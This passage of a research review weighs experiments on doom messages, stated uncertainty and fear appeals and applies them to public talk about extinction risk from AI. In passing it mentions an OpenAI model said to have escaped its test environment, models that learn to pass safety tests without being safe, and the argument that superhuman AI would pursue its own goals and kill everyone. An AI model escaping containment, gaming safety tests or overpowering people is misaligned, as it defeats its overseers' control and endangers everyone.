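| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
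| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines distracted people. The one negative effect narrowly missed significance, and the third experiment did not replicate it. Judging by the third experiment's uncorrected p-values, falls of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales are unlikely. After reading about extinction, participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

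However, participants rated each harm separately, so they did not have to choose between harms the way a government with time for only one AI bill would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Reading five headlines in one sitting also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

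Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes across the experiments, including whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development and whether they supported AI regulation. They did not measure fatalism or trust in the source. Their article analyses only capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether the extra concern led to policy support or action.

### Which warnings people say would move them

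Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would mobilise the public. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting an elected politician. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

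The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each message therefore appeared about three times per person, and its score depended on how often people picked it as most rather than least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs scored highest on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last. The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but the detailed results put it fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

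"Mobilising" here means that people preferred one message to others when asked about taking action. They didn't have to sign anything or contact anyone. The scores are also relative, so some theme had to come last. To use invented figures, an extinction message could rank last if it persuaded 30% of readers to sign a petition and a jobs message persuaded 31%, or if the figures were 0% and 3%. Measuring the effect of each message would require showing it to a separate group and comparing that group with one that read no message.

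Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and used comparable persuasive tactics across themes. They could not match the messages in severity, timing or plausibility, because extinction is a worse and less familiar event than losing a job. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also pull down the average. A story about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real did so badly that it lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, that average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

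Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for messages about extinction to people's tendencies to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI warnings. The messages about weapons of mass destruction also count against the first explanation, because they raised the prospect of mass death and still did better than those about existential risk. The paper cites *The Day After* as a film that succeeded because its audience could relate it to the Second World War, but most surveys of viewers found no change in their views on nuclear policy.

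Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier survey of about 10,000 people had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The four present the message test as validation of their argument, so they had an interest in the result. But they also want governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them, so they had no obvious wish for extinction messages to fail.

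Some opponents object to this kind of research altogether. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* criticises organisations for surveying people to find whatever messages will turn them against AI. This criticism is a reason to ask whether campaigners believe the messages they choose, but it does not show that the ranking is wrong.

A British trial with a stronger design also ranked extinction last. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the research group Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial in March 2026 that measured 3,467 adults' willingness to act after reading about AI harms. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

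An index that gives the best theme exactly 100 is probably relative, and a wide gap on it could reflect a small difference in behaviour. Extinction's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that it was one-seventh as effective as environmental harm. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the lab planned eight conditions per country. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and petition signing would have to differ by about 8 percentage points between two groups for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

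The American and British results agree on extinction but not on jobs. Jobs came first in one test and in the middle in the other. The American test did not include environmental harms. Both tests compared opening with extinction to opening with something else, and extinction might do better later in a message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who used a dial to react as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then raising future catastrophes. This sequence appealed to men and women of both ideologies, but approving of a message in a focus group is even further from taking action than signing a petition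 is.

### Before and after a talk on extinction

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The title is a conditional doom message, because it presents catastrophe as certain if anyone builds superhuman AI but leaves open whether anyone will. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

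*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of attendees before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

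The 20-point rise in the median overstates how far most people moved. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. The median can jump 20 points when only a few people move from one range to the next. The average, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

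People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert result is based on ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates. If each expert had the same 22% chance of raising their estimate as people with a great deal of familiarity, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did (0.78¹⁰), so they may not differ from that group. The experts also classified themselves, and did so after the event, when the discussion could have changed how expert they felt.

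Without a control group, it is hard to tell which part of the event changed people's answers. Outside news is an unlikely cause, because the surveys were only about an hour apart. But attendees heard a confident speaker in a room of interested people and then saw the same question again. Some may have raised their answer because they felt they were expected to. Asking the audience of an unrelated talk the same questions twice would show how much repetition alone changes answers.

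Forty people also dropped out after the first survey, perhaps because the talk annoyed them. The falls would equal the rises only if at least 23 of these 40 had lowered their estimates and none of the others had raised theirs. That seems unlikely, so the average direction of change is probably right for the people who took the first survey.

There is little reason to expect the same change in the general public. People who attend a talk on a book with this title are already interested, and their median answer before the talk was 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, though that question did not assume unimpeded development. The Harvard survey had no follow-up, so the increase may have faded, as thoughts of nuclear war did after *The Day After*.

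A higher estimate is not evidence of fatalism either, because the question assumed that nobody would intervene much. A person could answer 95% and still think that regulation would prevent the disaster. Respondents had not become indifferent, since agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. But the survey did not measure whether they thought action would work, or whether they trusted Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the paper and so has an interest in the result.

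### Articles about AI's benefits

An American experiment in May 2024 tested optimistic messages about AI. One group read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another group read an article of similar length about risks in the same areas, including surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI. The table shows how much each group's average ratings on seven-point scales differed from the control group's.

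| Rating | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect daily life positively | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Science solves problems rather than creating new ones | no significant change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all problems before releasing more AI | no significant change | +0.31 |

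The risks article had larger effects than the benefits article on every measure. The benefits article made people more favorable toward AI without significantly reducing their support for regulation, since someone can welcome better diagnoses and still want rules. In another online experiment, positive messages about AI's environmental impact did reduce support for regulation, perhaps because they addressed the harm that the rules would limit.

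General support for AI regulation may also already be too high for messages to raise it much. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters supported oversight under several question wordings and preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. A message might strengthen mild support, or change which rules people want, without much effect on whether they want any.

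In the May 2024 experiment, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which could have affected the results because no one in the control group could be removed this way. The final groups had 829 people for benefits, 877 for risks and 1,330 for the control. If the groups started at equal size, about a third of the people assigned to an article were lost, and those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI.

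Neither article promised rescue or warned of certain catastrophe. An earlier American experiment came closer, with single-sentence messages that AI can "solve many of the world's problems" or that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% with the positive message and 55% with the negative one. Longer articles seem to have more effect, though they also contain more arguments.

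*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus also raised support for AI. But no published experiment appears to have promised people that advanced AI would be safe and then told them that it had failed, as researchers did with vaccines. The evidence on optimism therefore covers its immediate appeal, but not what happens to trust when the promise turns out to be false.

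### Stated certainty and trust in the speaker

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared a message that AI will certainly cause extinction with one that states a probability of extinction. None appears to have measured how such a warning affects trust in the person or organisation that gives it.

In a pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts arguing that AI is dangerous: a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control of AI. Afterwards, 79% said that the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. The story scored highest on average, but the differences between the texts were not significant (p = 0.18). Wilson had no control group, and 20 of the participants were his friends and family. He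 also asked people to report their own change of mind, which encourages them to say that the text worked.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read the AI researcher Stuart Russell's case for concern, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. The texts differ in writer, argument and style, so this design cannot isolate the effect of stated certainty.

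Researchers have measured trust in AI systems more often than trust in people who warn about them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), the 384 people who received structured information about the risks of using chatbots for health advice trusted the chatbots less than the 116 who did not (d = −0.45), but felt no better able to decide when to rely on them. Lower trust may be the right response to a warning about a fallible tool, but it doesn't show whether people thought the warning was honest.

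The speaker's reputation could matter a great deal. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), a survey, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. People may therefore be more suspicious of an AI company that gives a 20% chance of catastrophe than of a university scientist who gives the same figure.

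People's views on AI policy also vary with which institutions they trust. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. These are correlations, and people who already dislike regulation may find companies more trustworthy. But they make it risky to treat trust as a single outcome, because a warning that damaged trust in AI companies could increase support for regulation, while one that damaged trust in government could reduce it.

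## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers who tested frightening messages mostly measured policy support and behaviour, while those who tested stated uncertainty mostly measured trust. The table compares the main randomised experiments. It leaves out the surveys around *The Day After* because nobody assigned viewers to the film at random. "Not measured" means that the main published results do not include the outcome. The fatalism column also includes related beliefs about whether action can work.

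| Experiment | What was varied | Fatalism | Message credibility | Source trust | Policy support | Behaviour or intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Willer, students | Apocalyptic or hopeful ending to a climate article | More faith in a solution after the hopeful ending | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Doom message or a passage from a novel | Not measured | Not measured | Control group only | No average change, lower among doubters | More sharing, fewer trees planted |
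| Inflation Reduction Act survey | Bleak preamble or none | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Lower among Independents | Not measured |
| Kohl and Stenhouse | Article with a climate deadline or no article | Felt more able to act | Not measured | Not measured | Higher | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Lake-freeze record or temperatures | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
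| Howe and colleagues | Range or single figure for sea level | Not measured | Higher with a range | Higher with a range | Not measured | Not measured |
| van der Bles and colleagues | Range, vague caveat or plain figure | Not measured | Slightly lower with a range, much lower with a caveat | Unchanged with a range, slightly lower with a caveat | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range, vague caveat or plain figure | Not measured | Slightly lower with either | Unchanged with a range, slightly lower with a caveat | Not measured | Not measured |
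| LeClerc, salting game | Temperature alone, with yes-or-no advice, or with a probability | Not measured | Highest with a probability | Not measured | Not measured | Best decisions with a probability |
| Hayes and Clerk | Essay calling the virus unstoppable or no essay | Slightly higher | Not measured | Not measured | No change | Part of the same score |
| Akesson and colleagues | One patient infects five people or two | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Slightly less willing to take precautions after "five" |
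| Petersen and colleagues | Open or vague description of a vaccine | Not measured | Not measured | Higher when open about drawbacks | Not measured | Less willing to be vaccinated when told of drawbacks |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues | Range or single figure for a vaccine | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Same willingness at first, higher with an effectiveness range after bad news |
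| Batteux and colleagues | Confident or uncertain vaccine announcement | Not measured | Not measured | Same at first, fell less after an uncertain announcement | Not measured | Same at first, then a smaller fall in willingness |
| Dries and colleagues, reversed claim | Caveat or none before the reversal | Not measured | Not measured | Held up better with a caveat | Not measured | Not measured |
| Böhm and colleagues | New, old or no CDC statement on vaccines and autism | Not measured | Not measured | Lower after the new statement | Not measured | Less willing to be vaccinated after the new statement |
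| Ingram | Nuclear winter infographics or none | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Support for a nuclear strike about 3 points lower | Not measured |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines or none | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Asked but not analysed | Asked but not analysed |
| American AI articles, May 2024 | Article on benefits, article on risks, or neither | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Regulation more important after the risks article | Not measured |

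No experiment in the table has results for both fatalism and source trust, or for both source trust and policy support. These experiments therefore can't show whether a message that protects trust in scientists also protects support for the laws they recommend. The preregistration for the *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites an experiment in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that behaviour or policy needed to change. A call for change resembles efficacy information, so adding a remedy to a warning could also lower trust in scientists, an effect that research on frightening messages rarely measures.

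None of the experiments tests the full contrast between dichotomous and graded framing. A full test would keep the danger, the speaker and the suggested action the same, while one group read about two outcomes with no stated doubt and the other read probabilities for several outcomes. Liu and colleagues compared yes-or-no data with continuous data, but asked only about perceived change and impact. LeClerc compared yes-or-no advice with the probability of frost, but the advice was about what students should do, not how likely frost was. The task was also a game about road salt, which gives players little reason to become fatalistic.

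### Pooled evidence on stated uncertainty

In a 2026 meta-analysis, Dries and colleagues pooled 28 experiments and found no overall effect of stated uncertainty on trust in the source. Pooling can reveal effects too small for any single experiment to show. Individually, 23 of the experiments showed no effect. A null result from a small experiment is weak evidence, but if admitting uncertainty usually did serious damage to trust, more of the 28 should have shown it.

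The review also criticises the control messages, some of which expressed certainty while others merely left uncertainty out. "17% of patients need hospital care" gives no indication of how certain the figure is, whereas "we know that exactly 17% need hospital care" presents it as certain. A caveat might lower trust compared with the plain figure but raise it compared with the claim of exactness, if readers find that claim implausible. Only the claim of exactness resembles a doom message or a promise of complete safety, so a comparison with the plain figure provides little evidence about dichotomous framing.

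In 18 of the 28 experiments, the control texts also expressed uncertainty, with words such as "about" or "maybe", according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a magazine article about the review. These experiments compared some uncertainty with more uncertainty, which could hide a real effect. In nine experiments, the researchers also changed the text's complexity or added unrelated information. The seven experiments without these problems together also showed no effect on trust, though their average is less precise than the average of all 28.

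The other criticism concerns fictitious speakers. Reporterzy.info reports that 27 of the 28 experiments used invented texts and that 15 named no author. An invented agency has told readers nothing before, so its caveat cannot contradict an earlier statement. Real agencies have supporters and opponents, who may interpret the same caveat differently. The CDC experiment used a real agency's published wording and found lower trust, but that wording also included an accusation that health authorities had ignored evidence.

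According to Reporterzy.info, numbers calm readers more than words do. An exploratory subgroup analysis in the review found no such difference, so the better evidence comes from experiments that compared the formats directly. In four online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a vague caveat made people think a figure was much more uncertain (d = 0.88), while a range had about half that effect (d = 0.43). Ranges may therefore lower trust less partly because they convey less doubt. That is probably not the whole explanation, since the vague caveat lowered trust in the number nearly four times as much as the range did.

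Guo and colleagues pooled 43 articles, containing 71 experiments with about 63,000 people, and distinguished between epistemic, consensus and technical uncertainty. Technical uncertainty means imprecision in measurements or models, which speakers usually express as a range or a probability. Epistemic uncertainty slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09). Consensus uncertainty (d = −0.12) and technical uncertainty (d = −0.15) made attitudes towards the message's subject slightly less favourable, but did not significantly affect credibility.

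These effects are tiny. With a d of 0.09, about 54% of people who read the caveat would give a higher credibility rating than the average person who did not. The lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero, and the result for technical uncertainty and attitudes comes from only three experiments. Guo and colleagues did not separate message credibility from source trust, so their average could combine a fall in one with a rise in the other.

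Gustafson and Rice had reached a more favourable conclusion about technical uncertainty. In their review of 68 experiments, it had only positive or null effects, while consensus uncertainty never had a positive effect. The difference may come partly from their method, which sorted results into positive, negative and null, so a small negative effect that missed statistical significance counted as null. Pooling experiments can reveal such effects. When van der Bles and colleagues gave a number with a range, for example, the loss of trust in the number was not significant in some of their experiments but was significant when they combined all four.

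The definitions of "technical uncertainty" also differed. Gustafson and Rice used the term for error ranges and probabilities, whereas Guo and colleagues also included vague sentences such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower". Vague caveats tend to do more damage than ranges, so grouping the two could make technical uncertainty look more harmful than a range alone.

### Fear appeals with and without a remedy

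A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they do not follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction (d = 0.29). The effect was positive without efficacy information (d = 0.21) and larger with it (d = 0.43). Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though this comparison used only 21 samples and had a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction. The researchers concluded that there were no known circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

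Peters, Ruiter and Kok had used stricter inclusion criteria in *Threatening communication* (2013), which covered only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. They and two colleagues later argued that a threat has no effect, or may backfire, unless people believe that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out.

The critics are right to want threat and efficacy varied in the same experiment, because Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages from different experiments, which may also have differed in topic and audience. Some experiments in their database did vary efficacy, with mixed results. In one by Wong and Cappella (555 people), the threat had no effect when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (d = 0.81). In one by Self and Rogers (84 people), the threat seemed to backfire when efficacy was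 low (d = −0.55) but worked when it was high (d = 0.64). But Ordoñana and colleagues (92 people) found similar effects with an efficacy message (d = 0.52) and without one (d = 0.59). So a fear appeal can fail or even backfire in some experiments although the average effect is positive.

In a later exchange, critics and defenders of fear appeals agreed that threats have small effects at best on people who doubt they can act. They disagreed about whether the usual result is a weak effect or a backfire.

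This research applies only partly to doom messages. A fear appeal describes a danger that people can avoid by taking its advice, so even one without efficacy information implies that the outcome is still undecided. A message that catastrophe is certain whatever people do is not a fear appeal in this sense. The advice was also usually something one person could do, such as getting vaccinated, and 202 of the 248 samples were about health. The average effect of 0.29 therefore does not contradict the 63-country tournament, where a frightening text that recommended no action did not raise belief or policy support.

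### Why some findings seem to conflict

The findings that seem to favour dichotomous messages do not conflict with those that seem to favour graded ones, because the studies varied different things and measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues changed the kind of data and found that yes-or-no lake charts made people think climate change had affected a town more. Van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues added uncertainty ranges to a number and found that trust in its source stayed largely intact. A lake chart might make a danger seem greater and still reduce trust in whoever published it, but nobody has tested this. Howe and colleagues measured both trust and perceived seriousness in their sea-level experiment, and the full range raised both.

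The doom message in the 63-country tournament increased sharing but appeared to reduce tree planting, even though the participants were mostly the same. Sharing a tip took far less effort than planting trees, and the length of the message may also have discouraged planting.

Fear appeals show a similar pattern. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that they had a larger effect on one-time actions (d = 0.43) than on repeated ones (d = 0.21). A review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Campaigners who judge a frightening message by how often it is shared or by people's stated intentions may therefore overestimate its effect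 on behaviour.

The vaccine experiments had different results on whether candour reduces compliance, but they tested candour about different things. Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust in health authorities but made people less willing to take the vaccine. In the experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues, giving ranges did not reduce initial willingness. People who read about drawbacks learned that the vaccine was worse than they might have hoped, while people who saw a range read the same central estimate as everyone else.

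Someone may decline a vaccine because they believe an official who says it has drawbacks, so lower compliance is not evidence of lower trust. In the analysis by Guo and colleagues, no kind of uncertainty significantly changed people's intentions, though only three of the experiments on technical uncertainty measured intentions.

### Differences between audiences

In the vaccine and hurricane experiments by Dries and colleagues, the effect of a caveat depended on readers' prior beliefs. Readers' tolerance for uncertainty may matter too. In *Too sure or not sure enough*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) gave Americans extracts from journalism about brain imaging that presented the field either as full of uncertainty or as almost ready to read minds. Among readers with high science literacy, trust in the writer seemed to depend on whether the writer's uncertainty matched the reader's tolerance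 for it. Those comfortable with open questions might distrust the mind-reading version, while those who dislike them might distrust the cautious one.

This finding was exploratory, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. It also fits poorly with the account by Reporterzy.info, which says that tolerance for ambiguity, education and political views made no difference in the experiments that Dries and colleagues reviewed. The pattern may not have shown up in those experiments if they analysed all readers together. People with little scientific knowledge may not notice how uncertain a text is, so including them would dilute the effect.

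The effect of uncertainty on credibility may also depend on culture and subject. Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered credibility in countries where people tend to feel threatened by uncertain situations (d = −0.15), but not elsewhere (d = 0.01). However, most of the evidence from the more uncertainty-averse countries came from the 12-country experiment by Kerr and colleagues. Uncertainty also slightly lowered the credibility of health messages (d = −0.08), but not of messages about technology or the environment. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people may accept uncertainty more readily when the situation is obviously uncertain, as it was early in the pandemic. If so, an experiment's result could depend on its date as well as its subject.

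The effects of fear appeals seem to depend on the sex of the audience. Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects in samples with more women. This fits McClenney's account of the nuclear arms experiment, in which a frightening message made women more likely to act and men less likely. The pooled result makes that difference more believable, but it doesn't show that fear appeals backfire among men in general.

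### One reading and years of exposure

Nearly all of the experiments on uncertainty that Dries and colleagues reviewed measured trust immediately after people read the message. Studies of fear appeals were more likely to wait, but most did not. Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues classified by both delay and whether the message mentioned death, 194 were measured on the same day and only 27 after more than two weeks. The effects were no smaller in the later group, which suggests that the effects of fear appeals do not always fade quickly. But researchers who plan a long follow-up may also use a stronger message, so comparing different studies cannot show how quickly the effect of a single message fades.

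Repeated exposure is a separate problem, and the little evidence on it is old. In a 1973 experiment by Kirscht and Haefner, included in the fear-appeal database, the effect on behaviour was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. Each figure comes from about 30 people. Horowitz (1969) found an effect on attitudes of 0.37 after one exposure and 0.10 after several. Skilbeck and colleagues (1977) found that a fear appeal did worse than its comparison message after one exposure (d = −0.99) and slightly worse still after several (d = −1.23). All three results suggest repetition weakens fear appeals, but even together they are too imprecise to rule out chance.

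The megastudy on trust in climate scientists will include a follow-up after about a week, but only for the control group and the five messages with the strongest initial effects. Some of those messages will probably rank in the top five partly through luck, so their effects would look smaller a week later even if nobody had forgotten anything. Gretton and Mastroianni call for research on longer-term responses to uncertainty.

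Over the years, people also hear speakers who contradict each other. If one expert says that disaster is certain and another says that there is no danger, neither admits doubt, but the public still learns that experts disagree. In *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025), people judged sources of information about a medicine less credible when the sources contradicted each other than when they gave ambiguous information (d = 0.50). The gap was almost as large when the sources were doctors (d = 0.48). Gustafson and Rice's review does not cover this situation because they left out experiments that created uncertainty through several separate messages.

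## What the evidence implies for communicating about advanced AI

People who speak publicly about advanced AI disagree about both the risk and how to describe it. Advice on framing therefore has to start from what each speaker believes, because changing the wording can also change the claim.

### Four ways of speaking about advanced AI

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superhuman AI built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They argue that developers cannot choose or check a modern AI system's goals because they train the system instead of designing it by hand. A system far more capable than people would, in their view, pursue its own goals and have no reason to keep humans alive. They don't claim to know how this would happen, but they compare it to an ice cube melting in hot water, which anyone can predict without knowing the path of each molecule. As a remedy, they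 want governments to agree to stop the development of superhuman AI.

Other researchers give a personal probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'*, he considered the risk from existing models low, so his estimate is mostly about future systems. Semafor reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate".

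The heads of AI companies often present great benefit as the expected outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also hopeful in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Both men attach conditions to their optimism, with Amodei describing a world in which everything goes right and Altman writing that developers still have to make AI systems reliably do what people want.

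In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to bring gradual change without a decisive break. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories and offices were slow to reorganise around it. They expect accidents, misuse and inequality, and want societies to become better at absorbing such harm. Their argument depends more on how fast organisations adopt AI than on how fast its abilities improve.

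These positions differ in what they grade. Hubinger grades the probability but describes one catastrophic outcome, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe many degrees of harm and reject estimates of the probability of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an outcome that is nearly certain if one condition is met.

People can also give the same figure while holding different beliefs about that condition. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI will exist within a decade, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone, arrives at 10% (0.5 × 0.2). Someone who puts these chances at 10.5% and 95% also arrives at about 10%, but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger. A listener who hears only "10%" cannot tell whether the speaker thinks superhuman AI would probably be safe or probably won't arrive soon.

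### The case for stark language

If a speaker thinks there are only two outcomes and the odds are bad, softening the message would mislead people. A doctor who believes that a patient will almost certainly die without an operation should not say there is "some risk", because the patient would reasonably conclude that the operation could wait. Adding milder outcomes that the doctor does not expect would also mislead the patient.

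If every worried researcher softens their language, the public will infer that no expert is very worried. The reaction to Coxon's resignation suggests that many people had believed this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. Researchers had published such estimates for years, but few people outside the field had noticed.

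This argument rests on honesty, so it holds even if stark messages persuade nobody. It does not justify leaving out the speaker's own doubt or the disagreement among informed people. "I think this would almost certainly kill everyone" is as alarming as "this will kill everyone", and it correctly presents the claim as a judgement. A sincere speaker can also be wrong, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it is a mistake to describe the risk as having only two outcomes.

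### What carries over from other risks

Nobody has observed superhuman AI, so nobody can count how often it leads to disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should therefore not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. Insurers can count past car crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable records or laws to work from. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

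LeClerc's finding that probabilities raised trust in forecasts applies less well to advanced AI, where there are no past frequencies. Students in the salting game saw over many nights how often frost followed a given forecast, but nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction that way. The reassuring results on numeric ranges also apply less well. The range around an unemployment figure comes from a known method for calculating survey error, while a range for the risk of extinction from AI describes someone's doubt about their own judgement.

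LeClerc also found that people who knew the chance of extreme cold was 31% mostly declined protection that was worth buying. People might likewise hear a 10% risk of extinction as "probably not". But Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and Axios reports that his warning became far more explosive after Hubinger backed it. Apparently 10% does not sound negligible when the outcome is human extinction and the speaker works on the technology. Still, reading about a danger is much easier than paying to prevent it, so the finding about extreme cold could still apply to policy.

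Experts also disagree about AI much more than about climate change. Climate communicators can cite a scientific consensus, and in the 27-country experiment this substantially corrected people's beliefs about what scientists think. Someone who warns of extinction from AI can't honestly do the same, because estimates of the risk range from negligible to near certain. This disagreement makes it more relevant that people judge sources less credible when they contradict each other. Reporting disagreement within one message did only tiny harm in the pooled results, so a speaker who admits it probably loses little. Hiding it offers little protection, since the audience will soon hear someone else say the opposite.

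In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that nobody can put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a few months. One reason is that AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Another is that companies cannot easily tell whether training made a model safe or only taught it to do well on safety tests. This difficulty makes Howe and colleagues' storm surge result more important, because in that study adding a danger with no stated limit cancelled the trust gained from giving a range.

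A speaker could give a very wide range for a risk from advanced AI, such as 1% to 50%. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range made little difference, and Kerr and colleagues found no significant loss of trust when the top of a range was nearly three times the bottom. In the AI range, the top is fifty times the bottom. Readers may take such a wide range as a sign of honesty or as proof that the speaker knows nothing, and no experiment has tested which.

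Finally, many of the people who communicate about advanced AI profit from it. This limits how far results for statistical offices and health authorities apply to them, including Petersen and colleagues' finding that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust. Their financial interest also strengthens the lesson from Fukushima, where a power company's promises of safety gave it a reason not to add defences.

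A company's warning can look like an admission against its own interest or an advertisement for a powerful product. Coxon seems to have expected the second reaction, since PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Promises can raise the same suspicion, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies' talk of benefits can sound like propaganda. A researcher who resigns to speak gives up pay, which ought to make the warning more believable, but no experiment appears to have compared warnings from former and current employees.

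### The April 2026 dispute and the cost of false alarms

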